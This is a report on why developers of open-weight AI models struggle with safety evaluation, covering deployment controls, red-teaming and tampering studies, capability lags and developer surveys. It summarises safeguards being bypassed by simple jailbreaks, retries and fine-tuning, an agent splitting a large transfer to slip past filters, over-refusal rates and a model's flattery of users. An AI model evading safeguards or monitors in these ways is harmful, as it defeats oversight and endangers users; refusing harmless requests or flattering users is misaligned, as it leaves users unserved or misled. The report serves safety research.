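# Barriers to Safety Evaluation Reported by Developers of Open-Weight AI Models

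## Open-weight models, safety evaluation and control of deployment

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run and modify the model without an account with the company that trained it or a connection to its servers.

Developers that publish their models' weights run safety evaluations, which test what harm a model can do or enable, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures to prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter outside it. Companies that keep their weights private run such tests too, and much of the existing practice suits them better. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed an established set of risk protocols and found that many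 rest on the assumption that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. A developer who publishes the weights loses those powers over every copy that others download. The finding is partly a developer's own report, since Z.ai, a Chinese lab that publishes weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates what developers release. An open-source model comes with its weights and enough code and information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Tse and colleagues point out that most frontier releases include neither the training pipeline nor the datasets. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is an example. According to TechInformed, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and a custom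 licence that permits use, modification and distribution. Others can use these to run and modify Kimi K3, but not to retrain it from scratch.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which sends each request to the developer's servers and returns the answer. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 are closed. Developers of both open and closed models usually publish a model card, which describes the model and reports its test results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) found that model cards often omit how much harmful material the developer filtered out of the training data, which makes it hard to compare developers' precautions.

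### Who publishes weights

Some of these developers are very large companies. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December 2026, is the strongest American open-weight model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI develops both closed and open-weight models. Its best models are closed, but it has also released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

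Some start-ups that publish weights report that they struggle to raise capital because the economics look worse to investors when the weights are free, according to Hedlin (2026) in the opinion piece *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. EleutherAI, by contrast, is a non-profit research group. It has released its own models and has worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, on safeguards that are harder to remove.

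Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names Z.ai's GLM series, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese labs differ considerably in size and backing, so claims about Alibaba's budget may not apply to Moonshot's.

Downstream developers adapt or build on a model that another organisation trained. Many do so by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of examples, for instance to improve its Swahili or its knowledge of tax law. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite, so a downstream developer may unknowingly release a less safe model than the one they downloaded.

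### Kinds of safety evaluation

A capability test measures whether a model can do a dangerous thing. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from the first foothold to the end of the attack. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test on Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A completed run therefore shows only that the model can attack a small, weakly defended firm once someone has given it a way in.

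The two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for that comparison because they wanted to measure what the models could do rather than what they would agree to do. A refusal test measures willingness by counting how many of a set of harmful requests the model turns down. In AISI's testing for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). The testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

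In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, red-teamed Z.ai's August 2026 model and bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations at their request.

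A tampering evaluation measures what a model can do after someone has modified its weights or internal workings, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a study in which AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford subjected two kinds of model to hostile fine-tuning: models that had never seen certain harmful material, and models that had acquired their defences after training. Leaving the material out could be more than ten times as effective as adding defences afterwards. Defences that developers add by fine-tuning fail within minutes when the model is trained on a few dozen examples. Evaluators use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed.

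Test results alone are not enough to decide whether a release is wise, because the decision also depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that can write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) adds substantial marginal risk if no comparable model is available for download, but much less if four others are.

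### One model, released twice

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentator's newsletter (Maier, 2026). The model was then available in Moonshot's apps and through its API, but not as a download. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

Suppose that during those eleven days someone used the API to plan a break-in at a hospital. Every request would have passed through Moonshot's machines. The company could have screened the requests with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs and outputs. It could have noticed a suspicious pattern across several days and closed the account. If the user had got past the safeguards with a new trick, Moonshot could have changed the model overnight for all its users or taken it offline.

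From 4 November, the same person could download the weights and run them on rented hardware, where Moonshot would see none of the requests. A guard model released with the weights would be a separate program that they could choose not to run.

| Control | Behind the interface | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The developer screens every request and answer | The developer can supply a filter, which the user can leave off |
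| Monitor | The developer can log use and look for abuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Suspend users | The developer closes the account | No account exists; only the licence remains |
| Patch | One change reaches everyone at once | Each holder of a copy decides whether to adopt the new version |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working |

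The right-hand column applies only to downloaded copies. Moonshot still runs its own API and keeps every control there, so little has changed for customers who never download the model. OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI cannot roll back copies that others have downloaded.

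A developer keeps some influence over a model after its weights are downloaded. AISI notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Filters released with the weights still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and they save downstream developers from building their own. A licence can bind companies that have something to lose. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. These measures will not hinder a determined attacker, but a model's size may for a while. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter the file would be 1.4 terabytes. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from people with substantial computing power and expertise.

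The precautions a developer takes before releasing the weights therefore matter more. According to Maier's account of its launch post, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The eleven-day interval is a short example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored interface to open weights. Z.ai also delayed a release. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it warned that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

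### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The usual measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models is lag, which is how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a test. On general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind. Raschka, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points on 3 December 2026, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, with 323, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

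It is hard to say whether this general gap is closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, which looks more like scatter than a trend. These counts also exclude anything the closed labs have built but not released.

Government testers have studied hacking most closely. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it rests on fewer tests. It adds that the true lag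 may be a little shorter, since its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6.

A later estimate looks worse for open-weight models, but probably only because it measures the lag to a later date. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Epoch counted the six to seven months from those releases to October, when it made the estimate. AISI counts to the open-weight model's release, which would put GLM-5.3, whose weights were due at the end of August, around five months behind.

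AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot evidently left the model with a good deal of skill at attacking networks, whatever exploit-writing ability it removed.

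Even if open-weight models lag by a constant amount, the capabilities available to anyone keep rising. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own. That model scores 165 on Epoch's cyber index, five points above GLM-5.3. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox by reverse-engineering security patches that had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

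## What developers have said in surveys and interviews

Most of the developers whom researchers have questioned about safety are downstream developers, who did not train the models they work with. Three interview studies included about 26 people at organisations that train models, but only about nine of them were asked about safety or social harm. The two groups report much the same problems. They lack tests they trust and colleagues who know how to run them, and their users and managers seldom ask for the results.

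### People who train models

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding et al., 2025) has the broadest sample of people who train open-weight models. It draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects about how and why outsiders contribute to a model and who makes the decisions. The projects ranged from Meta and the Chinese company Ant Group to volunteer communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. A few of them mainly adapt models from elsewhere. Safety was not one of the interview topics, so developers mentioned testing only in passing.

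Several interviewees talked about computing power. EleutherAI's representative said that most organisations do not have the machines to train a language model, and a developer at Hugging Face described significant research costs even for its small SmolLM models. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it, so this complaint only partly applies to safety evaluation. The shortage of experts probably applies more. The interviewee from the SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish non-profit, said it leaves training to a small internal team because Poland has few other experts at that level. Such a group would also struggle to staff a red team.

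These projects cope by sharing tests. An interviewee from the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, said the institute could not possibly develop every benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) itself. EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs many benchmarks on many models. Anyone who adds a test to it can try that test on all the models it supports. Linåker and colleagues found that, after the initial training, developers collaborate on evaluation more than on anything else.

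Most of the testing the developers described measures how good a model is. BAAI's team checks several saved versions every two or three days during training, compares the finished model with other open models, and releases it if the results are good. The interviewee mentioned no safety result that could delay a release, though nobody had asked about one. The SpeakLeash Foundation came closer to safety testing when it ran a public survey on toxic language in Polish and received more than 60,000 responses. Such a survey is cheap and sensible for a small non-profit, but it would not work for the capabilities that worry governments most, because volunteers can recognise an abusive sentence but few could judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus are correct.

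An interviewee at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, said that organisations guard their training methods closely and that formal collaboration is much harder to arrange than informal chats. The secrecy extends to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to refuse requests, so it also limits what developers can learn from each other about safeguards. Meta grants access to its Llama models on application, but an engineer at Ant Group said he could not apply because his identity papers place him in mainland China. He would also be unable to run any safety test that depends on such a model.

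Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who write model cards and similar documents on open platforms for *Navigating Uncertainties*. Only two of them train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. One, in an academic group, said that people who build models have no particular training in safety evaluation and "don't really know where to start". His team had tested its model by chatting with it and looking for bad output. This did not show what kinds of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) the model produced or how often, so the documentation could only warn that such models hallucinate. The other, in industry, complained that everyone tests on different tasks and that some competitors publish only the more lenient of two scores on an instruction-following test.

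Only Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, directly asked people who work for model developers what stops them from evaluating. They held ten interviews of 45 to 90 minutes in September and October 2025 and spent most of the time on barriers. The paper describes the interviewees as representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers, although its appendix lists a PhD student, a university researcher and someone from a civil-society organisation among them. The other seven work at companies or non-profits, and readers cannot tell which of these organisations publish model weights.

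"Social impact" here covers seven things: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It does not include hacking or weapons. The researchers excluded evaluation reports that developers had produced with AISI and similar bodies from their dataset because those reports deal with matters such as biosecurity.

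An evaluator at a French company said that meaningful tests hardly exist for most of the seven categories and that designing new ones takes an enormous amount of time. Someone at an American non-profit cited a lack of research staff. Other answers were mostly about incentives. A model designer at an American company said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator, and that bias had become a lower priority because of the political climate. A Canadian interviewee said companies keep quiet about environmental impact to avoid looking bad.

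The interview guide may have influenced some of these answers. It listed example barriers for interviewers to ask about ("e.g., time, legal risk, reputational/investor harm, resources"), and interviewees answered in much the same terms. The interviewers also showed people charts of declining reporting before asking them to explain the decline. However, the company employee who mentioned the political climate did so unprompted and had little reason to invent the remark.

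Reuel and colleagues also scored how much detail about evaluations appeared in 186 reports that developers released alongside their models and in 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The scale ran from 0 (no evaluation) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (a result with little explanation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. This comparison favors outsiders because the researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations on each topic, which excluded outsiders who tested nothing, while developers who tested nothing were included with a score of zero.

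Meta reported its tests for bias in detail for its early OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. A lack of suitable tests can hardly explain the change. Reports on open-weight models gave more detail about financial costs than reports on closed models, but there was no clear difference on bias, sensitive content or privacy.

### Developers who adapt other people's models

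In late 2024 the AI Alliance, an association of more than 140 companies, universities and non-profits with an interest in open-source AI, asked its members what they needed for safety. Better safety evaluations ranked first, ahead of automated red-teaming and better guardrails (filters and rules around a model). Spisak, Greco and colleagues, who reported on the 110 responses, concluded that members still do not trust current benchmarks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety, also calls for more open safety tools.

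The Alliance's respondents were mostly users of models. About half came from enterprises, which made up only 19% of the membership, and they were building chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise documents. The models they named most often were OpenAI's closed GPT models and Meta's Llama, so their distrust of benchmarks isn't specific to open-weight models. Two thirds said they had not seen a use too risky to deploy. A company may be right about this for its own customer-service chatbot without knowing what someone else could do with the same weights.

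For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 downstream developers for about an hour each. They then turned the interviewees' complaints into statements and asked 86 other practitioners how much they agreed. The interviewers deliberately left "AI safety" undefined, and the interviewees mostly talked about private data, offensive or biased output, and unreliable answers.

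Most survey respondents (85%) agreed that missing benchmarks and metrics are a problem. One interviewee said that no metric exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Another found that the public benchmarks for his task often have little to do with his field. In Tang and colleagues' study, a developer of a story-writing model said that no good benchmark for storytelling exists, and he saw no point in reporting how well his model does mathematics.

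Agreement was high on nearly everything else as well:

| Barrier in Gao and colleagues' survey | Share who agreed | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% | 4.17 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% | 4.21 |
| No adequate benchmarks or metrics | 85% | 4.09 |
| No adequate monitoring systems | 85% | 4.20 |
| Unreliable methods | 84% | 4.13 |
| Too few people | 83% | 4.26 |
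| Unclear safety policies | 79% | 4.01 |
| Too little money and time | 74% | 4.00 |
| Safety measures reduce performance | 64% | 3.72 |

Poor documentation of models and datasets scored 4.26, the same as the shortage of people, so Gao and colleagues called those two the biggest challenges. The order means very little, because ten of the eleven barriers scored between 4.00 and 4.26, and differences that small among 86 people could easily be chance. Every statement also described a problem, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they read. The survey shows that downstream developers recognise these barriers, but not which one matters most.

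Poor documentation is a problem that the people who train or release models could fix. A downstream developer who does not know which tests a model has already been through must repeat them or take the model on trust. Yet some developers who write documentation see little demand for it. Two of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had worked hard to describe their models' biases and limitations, one of them after a red-teaming exercise, and received almost no response. Another said that his users skip the model card and ask him questions on Discord, a chat service. The complaints and the indifference may come from different readers, since a company facing an audit needs a record of the tests, while a hobbyist mostly wants to know what the model is good at.

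Some developers lack the specialists they need for safety evaluation. One who had such help, a developer of a model that handles both images and text, told Tang and colleagues that his organisation's ethics team had approached his group, tried to trick the model into producing offensive material and helped to write the section on risks, the only section the developers had not written themselves. Teams without that help tended to give general warnings, for example that a model may contain stereotypes. Gao and colleagues heard from a developer at a mid-sized organisation that had no AI safety specialist, and from one at a small company that had no budget to spare.

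When developers are free to choose their own tests, they choose convenient ones. The same image-and-text developer measured bias by gender, race and age with FairFace, an established benchmark, because it was easy to add to his code and other people had used it. He did not measure hallucinations because he rarely saw companies do so. Another developer said he would pick whatever is easiest to quantify. In Gao and colleagues' study, 14 of the 18 interviewees tested the safety of their models in some way, but the effort varied widely. One asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and checked the answers by eye. Another had a second language model grade the output for bias, hallucinations and harmful content.

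An industry developer in Tang and colleagues' study said his list of possible misuses was largely guesswork because anyone can download the model. He asked colleagues to try things out and then asked his company's lawyers, who came up with misuses he had not thought of.

Some developers think safety evaluation is someone else's job. One saw no need to report bias because both the dataset and the base model were public, and supposed that other people were probably checking. A start-up that makes small, efficient models tells users in its documentation to test the model again for their own purpose. This is good advice because a model can behave differently in a new setting, but it leaves the testing to people who, according to Gao and colleagues' evidence, often have no specialist to do it. The developer from the start-up believed his company could measure hallucinations and bias, but said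 it put efficiency first because efficiency sold the product.

### Companies that put models into products

The largest survey, SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, is also the least relevant to safety testing. It covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of those who used open-weight models had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. They complained most about deployment and scaling, maintenance, and infrastructure costs, and rarely about the models' performance.

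SlashData doubts that money or expertise explains the gap between closed and open-weight models in production. Among 954 professional developers, the share with closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share with open-weight models rose only from 53% to 57%. If resources were the obstacle, large companies should do better with both kinds. That argument is reasonable for deployment, though large companies might simply prefer suppliers that offer contracts and support. It doesn't establish whether resources limit safety testing, because a company can test badly or not at all and still ship the product.

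Mozilla, which ran the survey with SlashData, cites the results in calling for investment in infrastructure, tooling and governance around open models. Shrivastava (2026) reported the findings similarly in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, including governance among the things businesses find harder with open models.

The survey answers closest to safety concern "security and compliance". nocode.tech's *79% of developers use open source AI but only 51% ship it* reports that 26% of teams that had given up on open-weight models named this as a challenge, one point behind infrastructure and computing costs. In a 2025 survey behind McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 56% of respondents called it a leading barrier to adopting open-source AI. The phrase covers leaked customer data and missing certificates as well as models untested for dangerous behaviour,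 so these figures don't show how many respondents had safety evaluation in mind. A second write-up of the survey, McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, lists third-party evaluation among the ways organisations manage the risks, so some organisations evidently want test results that they cannot or will not produce themselves.

### Who answered, and how far to believe them

| Study | Who answered | When | How many | Barriers they named |
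|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linåker and colleagues | People from 14 open-weight language model projects, most of which train models | Published September 2025 | 17 interviews | Computing power, expertise, secrecy, competing software tools, firewalls and restricted licences |
| Reuel and colleagues | Seven people at companies and non-profits, two academics, one civil-society worker | September–October 2025 | 10 interviews | Few meaningful tests, too few staff, commercial priorities, reputational and legal risk |
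| Tang and colleagues | Two people who train foundation models, 15 who mostly adapt them | Published April 2026 | 17 interviews | Unsuitable benchmarks, no safety training or team, no view of later use, marketing, unclear responsibility |
| Gao and colleagues | Downstream developers | Published 2025 | 18 interviews, 86 survey responses | Too few staff, poor documentation, missing benchmarks, unclear policies |
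| Spisak and colleagues | AI Alliance members, about half from enterprises | Late 2024 | 110 responses | Benchmarks they do not trust, too little automated red-teaming, weak guardrails |
| SlashData | Developers adding AI to applications | May 2026 | 1,494 responses | Deployment and scaling, maintenance, infrastructure costs |

The largest gap in this record is China. BAAI and Ant Group are the only Chinese organisations among Linåker and colleagues' 14 projects, and neither makes the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen models. Tang and colleagues' ethics board restricted their recruitment to the United States and the European Union. All ten of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees were in North America, Britain or France, and people elsewhere answered their invitations much less often. SlashData reached developers in Greater China, but asked them about using models. The risk framework that Z.ai wrote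 with Concordia AI is closer to testimony from one of the leading Chinese labs, but the company chose to publish it, and no interviewer could ask follow-up questions.

Dangerous capabilities are also nearly absent from these studies. Five of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed raised malicious use, but they meant things like stealing training data or tricking a model into harmful output. Someone whose product answers banking queries has little reason to test whether the underlying model can break into a hospital network. Developers who release model weights have much more reason to test for this, but researchers have not asked them. The complaint that good safety benchmarks are missing therefore rests mainly on experience with bias, toxicity, privacy and hallucinations. It may well hold for hacking and biology, but these studies can't show that.

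The people who took part are probably more conscientious than most developers, since anyone who gives up an hour to discuss safety is likely to care about it. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 17 booked an interview and 13 attended. They found the other five interviewees through their own contacts, and the 86 survey respondents through a paid online platform. Reuel and colleagues relied on professional contacts and people those contacts recommended. The spot checks and generic warnings described above may therefore be better than what other developers do.

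Several of the sponsors and researchers also have a stake in the answers. Meta and IBM, which led the AI Alliance's safety work, publish open-weight models and offer guard models of the kind that respondents wanted improved. Hugging Face staff helped write two of the interview studies, one of which included Hugging Face's own model team in its sample. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some of their co-authors contributed to models or evaluations in the dataset. These interests do not make the findings false, and Gao and colleagues, who are university researchers with no model to promote, also heard about the lack of benchmarks.

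A deeper problem with self-reports is that people are not always right about their own reasons. One developer told Tang and colleagues that bias and toxicity are far too hard to measure because they vary from culture to culture. The researchers point out that methods for measuring both across cultures exist. He may not have known of them, or he may have been explaining after the fact why he had not tried. Because it is more comfortable to blame a missing benchmark than to admit to other priorities, the awkward admissions deserve extra weight, such as those from the start-up that put efficiency first or the company that evaluates only when sales or regulators require it. However, these admissions come from a handful of people and cannot show how common such priorities are.

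Gao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. About half the cases involved unreliable systems, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use. Survey respondents had rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important of eight concerns, though still 4.21 out of 5. The mismatch is suggestive at most, because the database includes incidents such as self-driving cars running red lights, and the researchers did not link any incident to the people they interviewed.

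Casper and colleagues found that the documentation of widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025 generally does not report tampering evaluations. Some developers may have run these evaluations without publishing the results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes, citing earlier interviews, that practitioners often build internal tests and rarely share them. Reuel and colleagues' guide included a question about which evaluations a company had run but not reported, and why, but nobody has published answers about tampering evaluations.

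## The case that shared tools and benchmarks are missing

Many people who work with open-weight models think developers mainly lack a common set of tools. They start from the idea that safety is a property of the whole system, not just the model. A hospital and a school can run the same weights but need protection against different mistakes. Whether a patient is harmed depends on the filters, instructions, monitoring and staff around the model as well as the model itself.

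A company that downloads a model's weights usually has to find input and output filters, connect them and test the result, whereas a company that rents a closed model through an API usually gets filtering from the provider. Thousands of companies repeat this work, and few of them have a reason to build a shared test for something like medical advice in Swahili. If that is right, a few well-made public tools would improve safety more than further demands on individual developers would.

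### The Columbia Convening

The fullest version of this case came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a workshop that the browser maker Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 people attended. The participant list in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* includes staff of developers that publish weights, among them Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Cohere and EleutherAI, but nobody from a Chinese lab. It also includes academics and officials from France and the US AI Safety Institute.

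Twelve of the participants had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background document. For each of several kinds of harm, from child abuse material to leaked personal data, the group then listed the tools they knew of at each stage of work on a trained model (collecting data, tuning, filtering, evaluating and monitoring) and noted what was missing. The resulting tables, in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, record expert judgement about which tools exist. The participants did not test how well the tools work.

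According to the participants, so many benchmarks covered ordinary harmful content that no standard had emerged, and tools that did the same job often could not work together. Datasets sorted harms into different categories, so anyone who wanted to combine two of them had to relabel the examples. Very few benchmarks or datasets covered other harms. The participants found no open benchmark for child safety, and laws on possessing abuse images make such data hard to share. Of the 20 filters they compared, 13 worked only in English and one accepted images.

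Protection was weakest for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by browsing, booking or paying. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, but most filters check one message at a time. The proceedings describe a banking agent that can read balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. A single $30,000 transfer would set off an alarm, but the agent could instead send three of $9,999 at three in the morning.

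The participants named five research priorities: ways for affected communities to shape safety tools, filters that developers can adapt and that handle more than text, a map of open safety tools and their gaps, safeguards for agents, and definitions of harm that include what governments and large companies leave out.

The proceedings do not independently confirm the AI Alliance survey, because they take part of their list of developers' difficulties from it and Joseph Spisak of Meta worked on both. Mozilla and Columbia also already favored openness, having coordinated a 2023 open letter that called it "an antidote not a poison".

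### Testing a model step by step

A small team can test a small model with little time and equipment. Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, did so on one laptop in about two hours for *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Gaikwad used a free translation model to translate 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the requests in English and in all five translations, and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Of the answers that Gaikwad counted, none of the 75 in English and 35 of the 375 in the other languages were labelled unsafe.

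Such a test begins with a choice of harms. Most teams take their list from a benchmark, along with its authors' assumptions. Gaikwad argues that an automated attacker can search a list faster than people can but will not detect that a harm is missing from it. MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks, gives a mild example of a missing harm in *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026). A user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. An encouraging answer would pass a generic safety test, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase about seeing someone off at a funeral.

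The choice of harms also changes the average score. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested commercial models against ten written policies. The models complied with the misinformation policy 95.7% of the time, but with the privacy and impersonation policy only 24.3% of the time. A team that left out privacy and impersonation would report a higher average for the same models. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing tool produced these figures.

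Next, the team needs prompts. Public ones are free, but the model's developer may have trained on them, and translating them adds errors. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, which had to translate more than 6,000 prompts. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and some prompts about illegal acts no longer made sense under another country's laws.

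Gaikwad treats results from machine-translated prompts as a lower bound, because guard models do worse on text with a local setting. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) suggests this assumption is unsafe. On HarmBench, five of seven leading open models gave harmful answers less often to prompts adapted to the local culture than to plain translations, but Apertus-8B gave them more often. A small team therefore cannot tell in advance whether its translations will raise or lower the score.

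When the team runs the model, some answers will look safe only because the model can't answer competently. Gaikwad discarded 25 copyright prompts because Llama recited English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Some of the Telugu answers in the government test were gibberish. Model size also limits what a team can test. Gaikwad's laptop had 24 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run a model the size of Kimi K3.

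Few teams can read thousands of answers, so they have a second model grade them. Vij and colleagues had people check the grader's labels. The people disagreed with the grader on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer. Nobody checked the labels in Gaikwad's test. Its highest Yoruba figure, 24%, comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker has read. Agents are even harder to grade. In results published by the UK AI Security Institute, automated graders disagreed with people about agents' safety at average rates of roughly 23% and 28%, usually because the graders were too lenient.

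Finally, safety scores need interpretation. Gaikwad recorded no unsafe answers to 50 standard English prompts, a result compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers of up to 7%. A low rate may also mean that a model refuses too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests. Good behaviour in normal use also does not predict behaviour under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, but that every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

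### How grading errors distort a score

Suppose a start-up wants to test its model for ten harms in 17 languages, with three types of input (text, images and speech) and 100 prompts for each combination. The model gives 10 × 17 × 3 × 100 = 51,000 answers. Suppose also that 2% of them are harmful and that the automated grader mislabels 5% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
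|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 969 | 51 | 1,020 |
| Harmless answers | 2,499 | 47,481 | 49,980 |
| Total | 3,468 | 47,532 | 51,000 |

The start-up measures a harmful rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 28% of the flagged answers are harmful, because there are 49 harmless answers for every harmful one. The errors also make improvement harder to see. If the start-up halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.9%.

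*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for this. People label a sample of the answers to estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it passes). The corrected rate is then:

(measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

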